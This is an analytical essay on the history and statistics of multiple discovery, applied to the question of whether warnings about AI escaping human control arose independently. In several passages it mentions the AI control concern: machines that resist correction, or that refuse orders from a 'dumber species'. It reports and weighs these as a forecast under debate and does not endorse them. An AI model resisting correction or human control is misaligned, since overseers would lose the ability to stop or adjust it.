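# Multiple discovery and the case for independent convergence on AI risk

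## The argument from independent convergence

Multiple discovery happens when two or more people, working separately, arrive at the same finding or idea. Sociologists and historians of science have catalogued cases for more than a century, mostly from mathematics and the natural sciences. Some people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) now see the same pattern in warnings that machines might escape human control. Samuel Butler gave such a warning in 1863, followed by Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good in the first decades of computing and a number of computer scientists more recently. The argument is that if separate minds kept arriving at this worry, it probably has some merit.

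The strength of this argument depends heavily on whether people reached the conclusion independently. Two histories of AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, give very different impressions of whether they did.

### Two histories of AI safety

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence for governments, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, traces concerns about loss of control to "the earliest days of computer science" and cites Turing, Good and Wiener as examples. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, start earlier, with Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* and Butler. They treat the modern alignment problem, how to make an AI system act on the values of the people it serves, as a refinement of an old fear that creations turn on their makers. They then follow that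 fear through Turing, Good and the writer Vernor Vinge to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005.

The rival history begins with transhumanism, the movement to re-engineer human beings through technology, and the circles that formed around it in the late 1980s and 1990s. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres set out this history in a 2024 paper in *First Monday*. Their acronym, TESCREAL, stands for transhumanism; Extropianism, its first organised form; singularitarianism, which expects runaway growth in machine intelligence; cosmism, which looks forward to humans merging with technology and spreading through space; Rationalism, the community around Yudkowsky's website LessWrong; effective altruism, a movement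 to do the most good using reason and evidence; and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future.

Gebru and Torres argue that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, rests on a set of values with roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They summarise this thesis in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded. Torres's encyclopedia entry, *TESCREAL*, dates the movement itself to the early 1990s. Torres was most explicit about AI safety in a June 2023 Truthdig article, *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, writing that longtermists "pioneered the field" because a safe AGI would make it much more likely that vast numbers of future people come to exist.

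The two histories conflict less than their tone suggests. Turing's warning predates the Extropians by some forty years, but Torres's claim is about who built the field, including its institutes, funders and vocabulary. Writers with no evident quarrel with AI safety support a fair part of that claim. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) says the AI safety paradigm "originates with philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky". The *Timeline of AI safety* marks 2000 to 2012 as a period of close ties to transhumanism and 2013 to 2022 as one of separation from it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has credited Yudkowsky with having "got many of us interested in AGI", according to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026).

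The histories differ on how many people reached the idea independently. If most of the recent warnings descend from one mailing list and a few books, a long list of worried experts may carry little more weight than the handful of people who first raised the concern. The idea's earlier history does not settle the matter either. Burden and colleagues write that the speculative arguments of the twentieth century had "a profound influence on later thinkers", and that Vinge drew heavily on Good. Such transmission, whether by reading, talk or teaching, can give an idea a long history without a second independent discoverer.

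When Bengio wrote about "rogue AI" in May 2023, Gebru tweeted that he had "decided to FULLY align himself with the #TESCREAL bundle" and pointed to his citation of Bostrom (People of Color in Tech, 2023). The citation shows that Bengio had read Bostrom by then, but not whether he got the worry from Bostrom or came to it through his own work. He would count as an additional discoverer only in the second case.

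Critics have disputed both Gebru and Torres's grouping and their history. Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, grants that people who disagree fiercely about AI, such as Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen, share assumptions that outsiders may miss. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding the rest, when an effective altruist may well find the arguments about AI convincing and dismiss transhumanism. The philosopher Seth Lazar objects that the TESCREAL account "ignores many other strands in the history of AI". Lazar's objection matters more for independence, because a separate discovery would have to come from a strand outside the bundle.

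The dispute continues. *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, repeats the TESCREAL lineage as the movement's intellectual history. In *Humor and Dread* (October 2026), Torres described talks with about fifteen academics and activists on founding an anti-TESCREAL institute.

### The claim and the four premises

The AI control concern is the worry that capable machines may act against human interests and that people may be unable to stop or correct them. It covers both machines that actively resist correction and a slower, passive loss in which people stop exercising control they once had.

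The *International AI Safety Report* defines "control" as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways. Other definitions are broader. Under the framework in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), people can lose some degree of control to systems far below superintelligence, and the potential for such losses has existed for a long time. The choice of definition affects how many authors count as having raised the concern. A broad enough definition includes almost every complaint about machinery, while a narrow one may leave only a few authors.

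A *multiple* is a discovery that two or more people make independently, at the same time or years apart, while a *singleton* is one that, as far as the record shows, was made only once. Calculus is a familiar example of a multiple. Isaac Newton worked out his version in 1665 and 1666 but left it in manuscript. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz developed his in 1675 and published first, in 1684. Newton's supporters later accused Leibniz of plagiarism. They had some grounds for suspicion, since the two men exchanged letters in 1676 and Leibniz read one of Newton's manuscripts in London that year. Historians now accept that Leibniz worked independently, largely because his dated notes show that he had the essentials before 1676. The sociologist Robert Merton, who shaped the study of multiples in the 1960s, thought they were the normal pattern in science.

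The convergence argument carries this way of thinking over to the AI control concern. In full, it needs four premises:

1. Several people reached the same claim.
2. They did so independently.
3. Each was more likely to reach it if it is true than if it is false.
4. The people counted fairly represent those who considered the question.

Therefore the claim is more probable than it would be without their agreement.

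The conclusion is only that the claim is more probable than it was before, and a claim that rises from a one per cent chance to five per cent is still unlikely.

The case of the American judge Richard Posner shows how the first two premises can be in tension. Posner discussed the dangers of AGI in a 2004 book on catastrophes. The *Timeline of AI safety* quotes a 2013 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the later name of Yudkowsky's organisation, saying that Posner's analysis "appears to be intellectually independent from the Bostrom-Yudkowsky tradition". This seems to support premise 2, but the post also noted a divergence. Posner feared machines that become self-aware, reconsider their goals and refuse to take orders from a "dumber species". A typical danger in the Bostrom-Yudkowsky tradition is a machine that keeps pursuing the goal its makers gave it, with terrible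 results. Posner and Bostrom agree that machines may be dangerous and uncontrollable, but disagree about why. Whether this counts as a multiple depends on how much of the idea has to match, and part of the evidence for Posner's independence is that his view differs from theirs.

Premise 3 can fail even when the first two hold. Stories of creations that turn on their makers are much older than computers. The legend of the Golem of Chełm, a clay servant that grew enormous and crushed the rabbi who made it, goes back to the seventeenth century. If people tend to imagine such revolts whatever real machines are like, separate authors would give the warning about as often whether or not it was true, and their agreement would not be evidence for it. Premise 4 guards against a different error. If a hundred people think about a danger and five find it serious, a list of those five looks like convergence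 to anyone who never hears of the other ninety-five.

The next two sections, on Merton's theory and on how often multiples occur, give the background to premises 1 and 2. "When two people have had the same idea" then tests premise 1, and "Independence and the tests for it" tests premise 2. The report applies both tests to the early authors, then to the computer scientists who have given warnings since 1994. The section on how far agreement raises a claim's probability covers premise 3. The section on agreement that does not come from truth concerns both premises 3 and 4, and the one on direct evidence covers how much the conclusion still matters when better evidence is available.

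### When an idea's origin counts as evidence

Accepting or rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé recalled that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a reverie about a snake seizing its own tail. A reverie is a poor source of chemistry, but benzene is a ring. Once chemists could compare the proposal with the behaviour of the compound and its derivatives, its origin no longer mattered.

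Some criticism of AI safety comes close to the fallacy. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), a study of the quarrel between AI ethics and alignment researchers, records an argument that the TESCREAL ideologies' influence "undermines the moral and intellectual legitimacy of the Alignment agenda". This would not show that the AI control concern is false, because transhumanists can be right about machines. It has more force as a complaint about an agenda, because who set a field's priorities, and what future they hoped for, may well bear on whether those priorities suit everyone else. Much of Gebru and Torres's criticism is of this second kind. In the summary on the DAIR page, they accuse the movement to build AGI of harming marginalised groups while using the language of safety "to evade accountability".

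Defenders of AI safety can make the same mistake in reverse by treating a worry as true because Turing had it. The convergence argument is also an argument from origins, since it bases the probability of a belief on how people came to hold it. Its defenders therefore cannot dismiss every question about origins as a fallacy, and they need to explain when a belief's origin counts as evidence.

A thermometer's reading is evidence about the temperature because the reading would probably have differed if the temperature had. Similarly, a person's belief is evidence to the extent that the person would have been less likely to form it if it were false. This is at least partly true of someone who became concerned about AI control by working through how machines pursue the goals people give them. If someone instead adopted the concern along with the rest of a movement's outlook, and would have done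 so whether or not it was true, adding that person to the list provides no evidence for or against it. Tracing a belief to a bad source therefore removes only the support it seemed to lend, and the claim is then as probable as the remaining evidence makes it.

This matters most when people cannot easily check a claim directly. The concern about controlling AI includes claims about machines more capable than any that now exist. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* described the evidence on the relevant factors as mixed, and experts as divided over how likely AI systems were to actively undermine human control within several years. When specialists who have seen the evidence still disagree, it is reasonable to ask how each of them formed their view. Brennan would put less weight on that question. On Brennan's reading, the real disagreement between Torres and the longtermists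 is about "factual matters", chiefly whether AI might cause human extinction within a few decades, and "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". Brennan is right that settling those facts would resolve the dispute, but in the meantime people still have to decide how far to trust other people's judgement.

### Muehlhauser's timeline

A decade before the TESCREAL dispute, Luke Muehlhauser (2012), then executive director of the Singularity Institute, compiled a timeline of new ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. It ran from Butler's 1863 essay to Vinge's 1993 essay. A reader doubted that the post had been worth writing, since knowing who first had an idea seemed little help in deciding what to do. Muehlhauser replied that the history could reduce "unwarranted hero worship". He also said there had been a remote chance of finding a good idea in the old literature,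 though he found none, and that the record could help people predict "how often people independently come to conclusions about AI risk".

It would be useful to know how often people with no contact with the Extropians or their successors arrive at the concern about AI risk. If this happened regularly, it would be hard to attribute the concern to one subculture.

The timeline, however, is a poor measure of independent discovery. Muehlhauser listed *novel* ideas, so a second person who reached an old idea unaided would appear at most in a "see also" line, though a count of multiples would need to include that person. The entries give dates and quotations but rarely indicate what an author had read. One possible multiple dates from 1966, when Dennis Feltham Jones published *Colossus*, a novel in which the superpowers race to build superintelligent computers and lose control to one of them, and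 a book by Cecil Maxwell Cade, in Muehlhauser's words, "argued the same thing". Jones and Cade may have worked without knowing of each other, or both may have drawn on the same Cold War talk; the timeline doesn't contain enough information to tell. Muehlhauser's own summary suggests that the ideas were not independent, since it describes them growing and changing as they "passed from mind to mind" over many decades.

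The gap is worse for the 1990s. Muehlhauser says the Extropians' mailing list, which opened in 1991, hosted hundreds of discussions whose ideas Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. The subscribers had agreed to keep messages from the early years private, so historians can't see some of the best evidence about who influenced whom.

Another reader raised what amounts to premise 4, and accused Muehlhauser of building "a cherry picked set" that left out the many capable people who were sceptical. When someone asked who had criticised these ideas before 1993, the reader answered that nobody criticises an idea until it becomes popular. If so, the early record will contain believers and hardly any sceptics, however many people considered the idea and dismissed it. Searching old publications therefore won't show what share of the people who considered it were worried.

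## Merton's theory of multiple discovery

Long before anyone compiled lists of warnings about machines, anthropologists and sociologists were asking why the same idea turns up in several places. Their usual answer was that an idea appears once a culture is ready for it. This could explain why people keep arriving at the concern about controlling AI, but it would not show that the concern is sound.

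### Kroeber, Ogburn and Thomas on inevitability

In *The Superorganic* (1917), the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber argued that biology cannot explain the growth of civilisation. He accepted that some people are born far more able than others. But he thought such people appear at a steady rate in every large population, so their talent cannot explain why calculus arrived in the seventeenth century rather than the seventh. In his view, their discoveries depended on what their civilisation already knew.

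Kroeber relied heavily on the example of Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, who independently arrived at natural selection. Darwin had left the idea unpublished for twenty years when Wallace's short statement of it pushed him to publish. Kroeber asked what would have happened if Wallace had died at sea and Darwin had fallen fatally ill before publishing, and was sure that others were close to the idea and would soon have done the work. He made the same claim about heredity. Biologists ignored Gregor Mendel's experiments of the 1860s until 1900, when Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak rediscovered his results within weeks of one another. Kroeber wrote that without those three, six others, whom he didn't name, would have announced the same principles within a year.

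Five years later William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a much longer list in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922). It had 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including the telephone and sunspots, which four observers found around 1611. Ogburn thought this happened because inventions combine things a culture already has. Once people had boats and steam engines, someone was very likely to put the two together. He was less sure about the wheel, which he thought people had probably invented only once, and he could not say what conditions would have made it inevitable.

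Ogburn and Thomas had to judge whether contributions were similar enough to count as the same discovery. They left out the circulation of the blood because Andrea Cesalpino's contribution differed so much from William Harvey's. They kept the nebular hypothesis, that the solar system condensed from a cloud, although Pierre-Simon Laplace worked it out in more scientific detail than Immanuel Kant. A stricter standard would have given them a shorter list and less evidence that discoveries are inevitable.

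### Singletons as interrupted multiples

Merton thought the study of the subject had hardly advanced in the forty years after that list. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, traced the main ingredients of the idea back to Francis Bacon and named some of the people who had since arrived at it, including Auguste Comte, Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein. It pleased him that the theory of multiple discovery had itself been discovered many times. But he did not say which of these people had read the others, so his list does not show that they discovered the idea independently. Ogburn, for one, had read Kroeber and quoted his catalogue of parallel inventions at length.

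Merton counted rediscoveries made years later, so Mendel and his three rediscoverers can form one multiple despite the 35 years between them. By the same rule, a warning from 1863 and another from the 1950s could belong to one multiple, provided the later author did not get the idea from the earlier one.

Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, drew on 264 multiples that he had studied with Elinor Barber. About two-thirds of them involved only two discoverers. Earlier writers had used such lists to show that multiples were common. Merton went further and proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples", and that singletons are "the residual cases, requiring special explanation" (quoted in the blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*).

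Merton explained apparent singletons, discoveries that seem to have been made only once, as multiples that publication had cut short. Once a result is in print, people who were working towards it stop and people who would have worked on it later never start, so the record shows only one discoverer.

Merton had several kinds of evidence for his theory. The best comes from unpublished work, because other scientists didn't know about it and so had no reason to stop pursuing the same discoveries. The physicist Henry Cavendish left many results in manuscript when he died in 1810. By the time James Clerk Maxwell published Cavendish's electrical papers in 1879, other scientists had independently discovered what are now called Coulomb's law and Ohm's law. Merton also collected reports from scientists who had dropped a project because someone beat them to it, or who published anyway with a rueful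 note about their predecessor.

He also pointed out that scientists hurry into print, keep quiet about unfinished work and fight over priority, as if they expected someone else to make the same discovery. In 1828 followers of the social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon were already describing men of science as haunted by the work of a competitor. Merton (1970), in *Behavior Patterns of Scientists*, found the same race for priority in James Watson's memoir of the discovery of DNA's structure. His rule of thumb was that when a biography says a scientist cared little about priority, it will probably show the scientist fighting over it a few pages later. Harvey Cushing, for example, described his fellow surgeon William Halsted as indifferent to priority. About twenty pages later, the book in which Merton found this remark includes a letter in which Halsted claimed to have anticipated a rival's work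 on cocaine as an anaesthetic by about six years.

The historian John Hedley Brooke, writing in the London Review of Books, counts this concern for priority among Merton's more plausible arguments. It shows that scientists often expect rivals, but it is weaker evidence that every discovery has them, because a scientist who could lose credit for years of work might well hurry even if the chance of being beaten were only one in ten.

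The hypothesis in its full form seems hard to refute. If a result has only one known discoverer, Merton can say that publication stopped others from finding it independently. If the result lay unpublished for decades and nobody else found it, he can say that somebody would have eventually, since the theory sets no deadline. Srinivasa Ramanujan filled pages with formulas in the last year of his life, and when George Andrews came across them in a Cambridge library in 1976, many were still new to mathematicians. Merton's hypothesis can accommodate even these fifty-six years without a rediscovery, though they look like evidence against inevitability. Kroeber had similarly protected his own version by insisting that Mendelian heredity "was discovered in 1900", when the world was ready for it.

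Merton's theory accounts for singletons, although *Final Multiple Discovery* (2026) reports a complaint from critics that it does not. The problem is that his account would fit any singleton. A narrower claim could be tested, for example that most discoveries would have had a second discoverer within twenty years. So could claims about how many discoverers each multiple should have. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, support Merton's core argument but challenge his statistical model, which the next section covers.

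### What is left for genius

The heroic theory of discovery credits all basic advances to geniuses. The rival environmental theory holds that geniuses were dispensable, because others would have made much the same discoveries without them. In *The Unintended and Unanticipated Consequences of Robert K. Merton*, Eugene Garfield (2004) recalls coming across Merton's work in a 1961 magazine article about whether geniuses are dispensable. Garfield was then developing the Science Citation Index, a database of which papers cite which.

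Merton thought the two theories conflicted only when taken to extremes. On his account, others would eventually have made each of a genius's discoveries, but it would have taken a large group of people to make them all. His main example was the physicist Lord Kelvin. Merton and Barber went through 400 of Kelvin's papers and addresses and found that he acknowledged at least 32 multiples, which he shared with 30 other scientists. Some of the 30 were great figures, and others were only talented. In this sense Kelvin was equivalent to a considerable number of lesser scientists. Edge, an online science magazine, quotes Merton as calling the genius "merely an efficient source of insight".

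Merton's equivalence does not justify counting a warning from Turing as equal to warnings from a dozen ordinary engineers. Kelvin matched a crowd because he made many different discoveries, but he was still only one discoverer of each. Turing's opinion may deserve extra weight if he was especially likely to be right about the future of machines, but that depends on his judgement on this subject, and his brilliance at logic is only partial evidence of that judgement.

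### The people who tried and failed

Merton was more careful about inevitability than Kroeber. In a multiple, if one scientist had not made the discovery, another would have, because another did. But historians rarely know how many others worked on the problem without solving it, or how many scientists of what ability it takes to make a solution likely within a given time.

Suppose each person working on a problem has a one in ten chance of solving it within a decade, independently of the rest. With twenty people at work, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent, and the chance that two or more succeed is about 61 per cent. With only two people at work, these figures fall to 19 per cent and 1 per cent. A historian who sees two successful discoverers may call the discovery inevitable in either case, although with only two people at work it was unlikely to be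 made at all.

Merton's interest in multiple discovery was practical. Governments wanted to avoid paying several teams to work on the same problem, and he warned that if they funded only one team, a discovery might become "anything but inevitable".

Leaving people off a list of warnings causes a different problem from leaving them off a list of discoveries, which is why the convergence argument needs its fourth premise. Omitting failed chemists from Merton's list makes discovery look easier than it was, but it doesn't make the discoveries any less true, because a chemist who fails to isolate an element has not concluded that the element does not exist. Sceptics about the AI control concern have reached the opposite conclusion from those who give the warnings, so leaving them out removes evidence against the claim itself.

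### Redundancy and shared error

Philosophers and historians had long argued that all but one of the discoverers in any multiple were superfluous, since the discovery would have happened without them. Merton replied that this assumes a discovery becomes part of science as soon as someone makes it, and Mendel's did not. He compared science to a noisy communication system, in which a message is more likely to get through if several people send it. Repetition takes effort but protects against loss and error. He thought there must be a best amount of repetition, beyond which more adds little, but admitted he didn't know how to calculate it. One stated goal of Garfield's index was to prevent unwitting duplication, and Merton, who became an adviser on it, was in effect arguing that some duplication is worth having.

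Merton also wrote that multiples confirm the truth of a discovery, "although on occasion errors have been independently arrived at". The convergence argument depends on how common such errors are, but he gave no estimate, and he did not explain when agreement confirms a result. If two chemists weigh the same compound on different balances, a fault in one balance is unlikely to affect both results, so their agreement is reassuring. But they may also agree because they both started with an impure sample from the same supplier.

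The discovery of Neptune, which is on both Kroeber's list and that of Ogburn and Thomas, shows that independent agreement can be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier separately calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to explain the irregular motion of Uranus. George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, doubted Adams's calculation until the summer of 1846, when he received Le Verrier's, which placed the planet within a degree of the same spot. Airy then asked the Cambridge observatory to search for it, and in September astronomers in Berlin found it close to where Le Verrier had said. Airy was right to take the agreement about the planet's position seriously, but both men also put Neptune much too far from the Sun, because they had relied on the same mistaken rule of thumb about the spacing of the planets.

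Ogburn and Thomas also listed a false theory as a discovery. They credited Johann Wolfgang von Goethe and the naturalist Lorenz Oken with finding that the skull is made of modified vertebrae, an idea that T. H. Huxley had done much to discredit in 1858. A later section covers how common such shared mistakes are.

### From discoveries to warnings

That error stands out because most of the cases on these lists are results that scientists had already accepted when the lists were made. Ogburn and Thomas worked from histories of science, which mostly record ideas that turned out to be right. Such a list cannot show how often independently reached ideas are true, because most of the false ones would be missing from it.

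The warning that machines will escape human control is a forecast, and people still dispute it. Neptune's existence was also a forecast, but an astronomer with a good telescope and a star chart could check it in a night. Nobody can check in that way how machines much more capable than today's will behave. And if people heed the warning and take precautions, the harm may never come, and its absence will not show that the warning was wrong. Merton had noticed in 1936 that a public prediction can change the events it is about. His example was Karl Marx's forecast of increasing misery among workers, which he thought had encouraged organised labour to grow and so slowed the trend Marx predicted.

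Merton's theory helps explain why the AI control concern keeps returning. He expected multiples when the necessary knowledge had accumulated and social needs or developments within a science had turned many people's attention to the same problem. Both conditions held in the first decades of computing. Engineers had working computers and programs that improved with practice, and the public was arguing about automation. Several people were therefore likely to wonder whether such machines might escape human control, even if the worry was mistaken.

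Kroeber had drawn a similar distinction in 1917. He wrote that the quick acceptance of natural selection "proves nothing as to the intrinsic truth of the concept" and showed only that the world was ready for it. The world's readiness for an idea does not show that the idea is false either. *Classics in Historiography of Science* notes that Merton explicitly rejected the view that social context determines whether a theory is true.

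Brooke describes two explanations for simultaneous discovery. In the first, evidence accumulates until the conclusion becomes irresistible. A philosopher of science has argued this about Joseph Le Bel and Jacobus van 't Hoff, who in 1874 both proposed that a carbon atom's four bonds point to the corners of a tetrahedron. In the second, people have the same idea because they live in the same kind of society. Darwin and Wallace both grew up amid Britain's industrial competition, and both remembered Thomas Malthus's essay on population at a critical moment. If the first explanation fits the warnings about machines, the people who gave them were responding to evidence that others can also examine. If the second fits, their agreement may be better evidence about the twentieth century than about machines. The warnings could recur under either explanation, so choosing between them requires examining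 what each person claimed and how they came to claim it.

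## How often discoveries are made more than once

The lists that Merton and earlier writers compiled prove that multiples happen, but they give no rate, because nobody counted the discoveries made only once or the ideas that nobody had. Without a rate, it is hard to say whether a few similar warnings about machines are surprising. Researchers have tried to estimate the rate with probability models and, more recently, by counting.

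### Price's orchard

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price suggested that multiples could arise by chance. Suppose 1,000 pickers in an orchard each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random, without seeing what the others do. Each picker has a 999 in 1,000 chance of missing a given apple, so the chance that all of them miss it is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. About 368 apples therefore have no taker, 368 have one, and 264 have two or more.

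This pattern is a Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when there are many opportunities and each has a small chance of success. If λ is the average number of pickers per apple, the share of apples with exactly k pickers is e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!. In Price's orchard λ is 1. The total of 264 matches the number of multiples on Merton's list, but this match depends on Price's choice of 1,000 apples, so a better test is how the total divides up by number of pickers.

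| People reaching for the same apple, or making the same discovery | Apples in the orchard | Merton's multiples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 368 | unknown |
| One | 368 | not counted |
| Two | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 15 | 17 |
| Five | 3 | 6 |
| Six or more | 1 | 11 |

The match is close for the smaller multiples. No apple in the orchard is certain to be taken, and more than a third are not. The 368 apples with one taker are true singletons, not Merton's interrupted multiples, because nobody else was reaching for them.

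If discoveries were close to inevitable, with each having a 99 per cent chance of being made, the average number of discoverers per discovery (λ) would have to be about 4.6. The most common number would then be four, and only about one multiple in nine would have exactly two discoverers, compared with two-thirds of those on Merton's list. But this argument assumes that scientists never talk to one another, which is untrue.

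### When news stops the search

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton developed Price's suggestion into a theory, in work summarised in *Select Publication Abstracts*. In 1978 he found that the Poisson distribution could predict almost all the variation in Merton's list and in Ogburn and Thomas's, and concluded that many possible discoveries are never made. In 1979 he used data on 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors to compare chance, genius and the zeitgeist (the intellectual climate of the time) as explanations. Chance explained the data best, followed by the zeitgeist.

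The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner objected in 1983 that this left out communication. In their model, each discovery makes a repeat less likely, as Merton had said publication does. If so, much of Merton's account would stand, because the list would still contain mostly discoveries made only twice even if many people had been heading for the same result.

Simonton replied in 1986 that lists of multiple discoveries showed no sign that news of a discovery put rivals off. In a Poisson distribution, the variance equals the mean. If news did put rivals off, discoveries made many times would be rarer than chance predicts, and the variance would fall below the mean. In three collections, the variance was almost equal to the mean but slightly above it, as if making a discovery once made it slightly more likely to be made again. The same pattern would appear if researchers ignored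 one another but some discoveries attracted more of them than others.

Simonton's reply deals with Brannigan and Wanner's specific model, but it is less convincing on how many ideas go undiscovered, which Simonton put at over a third. In another 1986 paper, Simonton simulated discovery in six ways, adding features such as news of successes and failures and differences in how likely each attempt was to succeed. All six versions produced the same mix of pairs, triples and larger groups, but they differed in how many ideas went undiscovered. The lists therefore cannot show how many ideas nobody found, and Price's figure of 368 untouched apples comes from his assumptions rather than from observation.

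### Longer tails

The Poisson distribution also fits the data less well than it first appears to. Li and colleagues compared it with four sets of multiples: Merton's 264, a list of 1,434 from Simonton, 880 from a database of protein structures, and 624 that they identified from citations. All four sets had more discoveries with a large number of discoverers than the distribution predicts.

Simonton found that a Poisson distribution fit Merton's list well, and Li and colleagues found that it fit badly. Both findings are reasonable. The distribution roughly matches the numbers of pairs and triples, which make up 87 per cent of the list, but it gives only about one case with six or more discoverers, where Merton had eleven. The mismatch begins with smaller groups. Under a Poisson distribution, the ratio of triples to pairs should be λ/3, the ratio of quadruples to triples should be λ/4, and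 so on. Merton's counts imply a λ of about 0.9 from the first ratio, 1.3 from the second and 1.8 from the third, when all three should agree.

A simple explanation is that λ differs between ideas, because a few ideas have a great many people looking for them and most have few. Li and colleagues take their results as support for Merton's view that discoveries are inevitable, but a long tail is equally consistent with popular problems having many solvers and most other ideas depending on one person.

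Their fourth dataset relies on a citation measure called the disruption index, or D-index. For any paper, Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite it without citing its references, Nⱼ is the number that cite both, and Nₖ is the number that cite only the references. The index is:

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

The score runs from −1 to 1. A paper with 60 citing papers of the first kind, 20 of the second and 20 of the third scores 0.4. A high score means that later authors tend to cite the paper in place of the work it built on. Li and colleagues argue that such a paper has displaced its most-cited reference, and they treat papers that displaced the same reference as candidates for a single multiple discovery. They began with 12,564 papers that had at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2. In a larger set of high-scoring papers, a paper and its most-cited reference belonged to the same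 field 62 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent expected by chance. This is decent evidence that papers that displaced the same reference address the same problem.

The citation pattern that Li and colleagues use to find multiple discoveries is not evidence that the discoverers worked separately. One of their examples is Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who each reworked Kurt Gödel's results on the limits of formal proof in the mid-1930s. Turing had his argument before he learned of Church's, so the case for independence is good. They also credit the double helix both to James Watson and Francis Crick and, independently, to Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray results before they built their model. The citation pattern is the same in both cases, and only letters, drafts and recollections reveal the difference. The method also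 groups papers by a work that they all cite, so every multiple it finds has at least one common source. Li and colleagues write in a caption that multiple discoveries "are not independent".

The index can also miss real multiples. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, point out that if one of two twin papers cites the other, later papers that cite both will count against the one that cited its twin. In the extreme case, this one citation moves that paper's score from 1 to −1. The ten landmark papers on which the D-index and their own measure disagreed most all involved simultaneous breakthroughs. In some cases separate teams had reached the same conclusion, but in others authors had split one finding across two papers, which is not independent discovery. The long tails in the other three datasets are unaffected because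 they do not depend on the D-index.

### Counting multiples

The economist Matt Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, collected several estimates of how common multiples are. In the oldest, a 1966 survey, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists whether anyone had ever published their result first. Of these, 63 per cent said it had happened to them at least once, but only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened on their current project. Clancy assumes that the respondents were on average halfway through their projects, which gives a risk of about 2.5 per cent per project. A scientist who faced that risk on each of forty projects would have a 64 per cent chance of being beaten to publication at least once, close to the 63 per cent in the survey. The survey's weakness is that it relies on scientists' own judgement that a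 rival had found the same thing.

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses much better data. It studies structural biology, where scientists typically work out the three-dimensional shape of a known protein. Journals require them to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank before publication, and the bank keeps it secret until the paper appears, usually two to six months later. If two teams deposit the same protein before either structure is public, neither can have copied the other's deposit. In 2013, for example, a team at the University of California, Irvine, deposited the structure of an enzyme bound to its partner protein on 27 March, and a team in Leiden deposited nearly the same structure a week later. The Irvine structure became public in June, while the Leiden team's paper was still under review.

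Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5 per cent. Clancy, using an earlier version of the study, reports that 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. The share of projects is higher because each race includes at least two. Both figures exclude teams that gave up before depositing anything, so the number of people pursuing the same structure was probably larger.

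The study also weakens Merton's argument from scientists' hurry to publish, because structural biologists who act as if they are about to be overtaken are usually wrong. The 822 whom Hill and Stein surveyed put the risk of losing a race between submission and publication at 27 per cent on average, but the actual figure was about 3 per cent.

Painter and colleagues tried to detect multiple discoveries from vocabulary. They listed the technical words in papers on evolutionary medicine from 1991 to 2006, then looked for new ones in papers from 2007 to 2011. Of 3,488 new words that later papers took up, 197, or 5.6 per cent, first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks this is too high, because the same author may have written both papers, and offers 2 to 3 per cent as a more plausible guess. Two papers can also borrow the same word without sharing an idea.

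The other two measures give far lower rates. Michaël Bikard's *Idea Twins* identifies simultaneous discoveries by looking for papers that later papers habitually cite together, and it found 10,927 pairs in the biomedical database PubMed. That is a few hundredths of one per cent of PubMed's 29.3 million papers. But a pair could qualify only if both papers had at least five citations and the full text of at least three papers citing both was available. Most of the 29.3 million papers may therefore have been ineligible, so the number of pairs is useful as a minimum.

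For patents, Clancy uses decisions in American priority disputes. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else had applied earlier. When two applicants claimed the same invention, the patent office opened an "interference" to decide who had invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Even if all of them involved true multiples, they would amount to about 0.02 per cent of the 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period.

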